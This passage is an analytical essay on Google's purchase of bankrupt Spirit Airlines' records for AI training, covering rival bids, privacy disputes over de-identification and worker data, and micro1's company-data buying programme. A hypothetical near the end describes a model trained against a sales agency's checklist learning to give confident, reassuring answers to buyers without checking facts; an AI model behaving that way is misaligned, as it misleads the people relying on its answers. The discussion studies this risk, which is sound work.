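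News reports disagree about whether the deal includes customers' data. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) lists booking and frequent-flyer information among the contents, but the court schedule includes only de-identified bookings and excludes the loyalty programme. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), citing court records, also reports that passenger profiles and loyalty records are excluded.

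The parties revised the agreement on 9 November. According to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the new version excludes Spirit's customer list and personal data. This probably means Google can get records of what passengers booked and paid, without details that identify them, but no frequent-flyer records. PPC Land reports that the August agreement left Spirit free to sell its customer list separately to travel and hospitality companies.

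### Rival bids and the fight over privacy

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers, was the runner-up at the auction with a bid of $7.5 million. Airways Magazine reports that Mercor had offered $10 million if it could de-identify the records with its own tools. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's offer, which gave that work to a third party. Travel Radar's (2026) account of the banker's court declaration also treats privacy as a deciding factor.

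In September another training-data company, micro1, offered $12.5 million. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, thought Google's bid was "actually quite low", SiliconANGLE reports. Micro1 promised to store the records in the United States and leave out disciplinary material. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company would also let an independent reviewer check a 1% sample before passing the data to "named AI-laboratory customers", though its filing did not name them.

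The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records* notes that courts rarely reopen an auction after it has closed. It adds that micro1's offer mentioned roughly 16 million customer chat sessions, which Google's agreement left out. The two bids may therefore have covered different records, in which case the extra $2.5 million doesn't show how much more micro1 valued the same ones.

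Employees had the strongest privacy complaint. The flight attendants' union told the court that the agreement's protections were written for consumers, although most of the sensitive material concerned staff. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the union objected that time cards, travel records and tax forms had no similar protection. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that supported the union in court, made the same criticism in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*.

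The method of de-identification was also in dispute. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August agreement let Google choose the de-identification firm, required Google to pay it, and let Google comment on the process. Constantin considers these terms standard commercial drafting, but far from an independent audit.

The agreement also required the firm to keep the links between records. If an employee becomes number 4417 in the payroll system, the same number has to appear in the shift records and the e-mails. A model needs those links to learn how a message from a crew scheduler led to a change in the roster. But somebody who knows which three days an attendant swapped shifts might also use them to find the attendant's number and look up their salary.

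Google replied that it would receive no personal information. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, saw a contradiction, because Google was objecting elsewhere to sharing its search data with rivals by arguing that such data are almost impossible to anonymise. In October, 121 members of Congress wrote to both companies asking them to halt the deal. They were concerned that ordinary de-identification might not be enough against modern AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

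The same month, a court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended approving the sale, with passengers' personal information excluded (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). Google then agreed with the union to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. It also accepted an independent review of the de-identified data and promised not to try to identify anyone.

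Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, at Google's original price. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) calls the sale the first agreement of this scale in the AI era. The article also quotes Arjun Bhatnagar, the head of a privacy start-up, who expects that if the records are copied, licensed or stolen, someone will eventually find a way to connect them to people.

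### What a model could learn from Spirit

The sale gives Google the right to train on a failed firm's records, but nobody has shown that those records have changed a model. The records had to be de-identified before Google could receive them, and Google has not named a model or product that will use them.

The Spirit records that Google can get could teach a model a good deal about how the airline's staff planned and wrote to one another, but less about how they treated customers. When storms closed an airport, staff sent each other messages about planes and crews, and Spirit's systems recorded which passengers moved to which flights. Google can get both the messages and the rebooking records. It doesn't get the recorded call in which an agent explained the delay to a stranded family, or the complaint the family sent afterwards.

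To protect privacy, the sale excludes customers' complaints, which are some of the best evidence that a confident promise was false. Refunds and vouchers remain in the original schedule, so a developer might infer some failures from them. But a refund record won't necessarily show whether an agent misled the passenger or the plane broke down.

The airline's failure is also weak evidence of the quality of any particular piece of work. A company can go bankrupt because of debt or fuel prices even if its mechanics do excellent repairs. Google could select the software changes that passed their tests, or the disruptions after which most passengers got home the same day, regardless of how the airline fared.

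### A billion dollars for company records

Operating companies can sell their records too. On 9 October 2026, micro1 said it would spend $1 billion over the next 12 months buying and licensing company data, with finance from Citi and Hercules Capital. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, describes the data micro1 wants and what it pays.

The list includes written procedures, internal documents, customer databases, project histories and quality checks. The company also wants records of how teams make decisions, and employees' feedback on AI outputs. It publishes three levels of payment:

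- more than $100,000 for a partnership that qualifies
- more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work across several teams
- more than $1 million for "highly unique" proprietary data

At the lowest of those rates, $1 billion would buy records from fewer than 10,000 companies, and at the highest, fewer than 1,000. Sellers keep ownership of the original data and can look at samples before micro1 uses them. Micro1 removes personal information "when relevant" and may rewrite some datasets to loosen their connection to the originals.

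The price depends on the quality, uniqueness and value of the data. The published criteria don't include the seller's profit, growth or customer satisfaction, so a mediocre insurer with unusual records could earn more from its data than an excellent one with typical records. Performance might still matter indirectly, because the programme is for companies with more than 30 employees and established documentation, and a badly run firm may have poor records.

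The threshold of 30 employees would also exclude most AI-run firms, which aim to operate with almost no staff. Andon Market would not qualify, no matter how well it did. Micro1 prioritizes American companies, then companies in other Western markets, and accepts material only in English, so its purchases will represent some kinds of business much better than others.

Micro1 plans to build the data into training environments, which changes how a habit could pass from a firm to a model. A model trained in an environment learns whatever earns a high score instead of imitating transcripts of what the firm's agents wrote, and the firm's records may only supply the setting.

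Suppose micro1 bought the sales agency's procedures and customer database and built an exercise in which a clinic asks about its old patient records. Checking the agent's answer against the product's specification would teach the model to look things up, but scoring it with the agency's own quality checklist, which gives points for keeping the buyer positive, would teach it to reassure the buyer. The model would then learn the agency's habit from the checklist, even if the training data contained none of the agency's sales calls.

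The amount a buyer pays is also a poor guide to how much weight the data carries in this kind of training. One company's procedures could produce ten practice tasks or ten thousand, and the developer can repeat each task as often as it likes.

### What buyers select for

The known prices fit the idea that availability matters more than success. Shao found no reliable market average for a failed company's data, but micro1's $12.5 million offer for Spirit's records was the largest of the few public examples. Turing, another supplier of training data, has bought five to ten codebases from failed start-ups for tens of thousands of dollars each on average. That code was for sale partly because nobody was still using it to compete.

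This could leave failed firms over-represented among purchased records. The evidence is thin, however, because bankruptcy courts publish sales that healthy firms can keep private. In its bid for Spirit's records, micro1 said it had completed more than 50 data deals in the preceding 45 days, but it didn't name the sellers. If most of those sellers were healthy, the public record overstates failed firms' share of sales. A developer could correct this by publishing the share of its purchased data that came from firms in bankruptcy.

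Over-representing failed firms would not necessarily make a model worse, because a record of failure can teach it what to avoid if training marks the record as a failure. A training environment might present Spirit's fuel contracts as they stood in 2024 and reward an agent for avoiding the losses that followed. Simply training a model to continue the airline's e-mails would also teach it the bad decisions, although one failing firm's records may have little effect, as in the worked model.

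Popular consumer products, by contrast, can supply more training data as their use grows. When more people use Claude's app with the training setting on, Anthropic can train on more conversations without negotiating a sale. Cursor's live training also drew more reactions as its customers did more work. A growing online platform can sell more text, and more recent text. PPC Land puts Google's reported payments to Reddit, an online forum, at about $60 million a year, six times what it paid for Spirit's entire archive.

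Success therefore seems to increase the weight of a firm's data in training most reliably when the firm trains its own model, belongs to the same corporate group as a model developer, or runs a platform whose users supply the text. An ordinary firm that builds on another company's model gets no automatic increase. For example, a law firm that doubles its business under an enterprise contract may add nothing to the next model's training data, while a freelance programmer on a consumer plan adds more as their workload grows.

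When developers buy business records, a harmful habit could even spread because it ruined the firm that had it. Suppose clinics sue the sales agency over its unchecked assurances and it goes bankrupt. Its administrators sell a developer the agents' e-mails but leave out customers' complaints, as Spirit did. The developer then has thousands of confident answers followed by signed contracts. The lawsuits might appear in the agency's legal files, but the developer could connect them to the e-mails only if de-identification had kept the links and someone checked.
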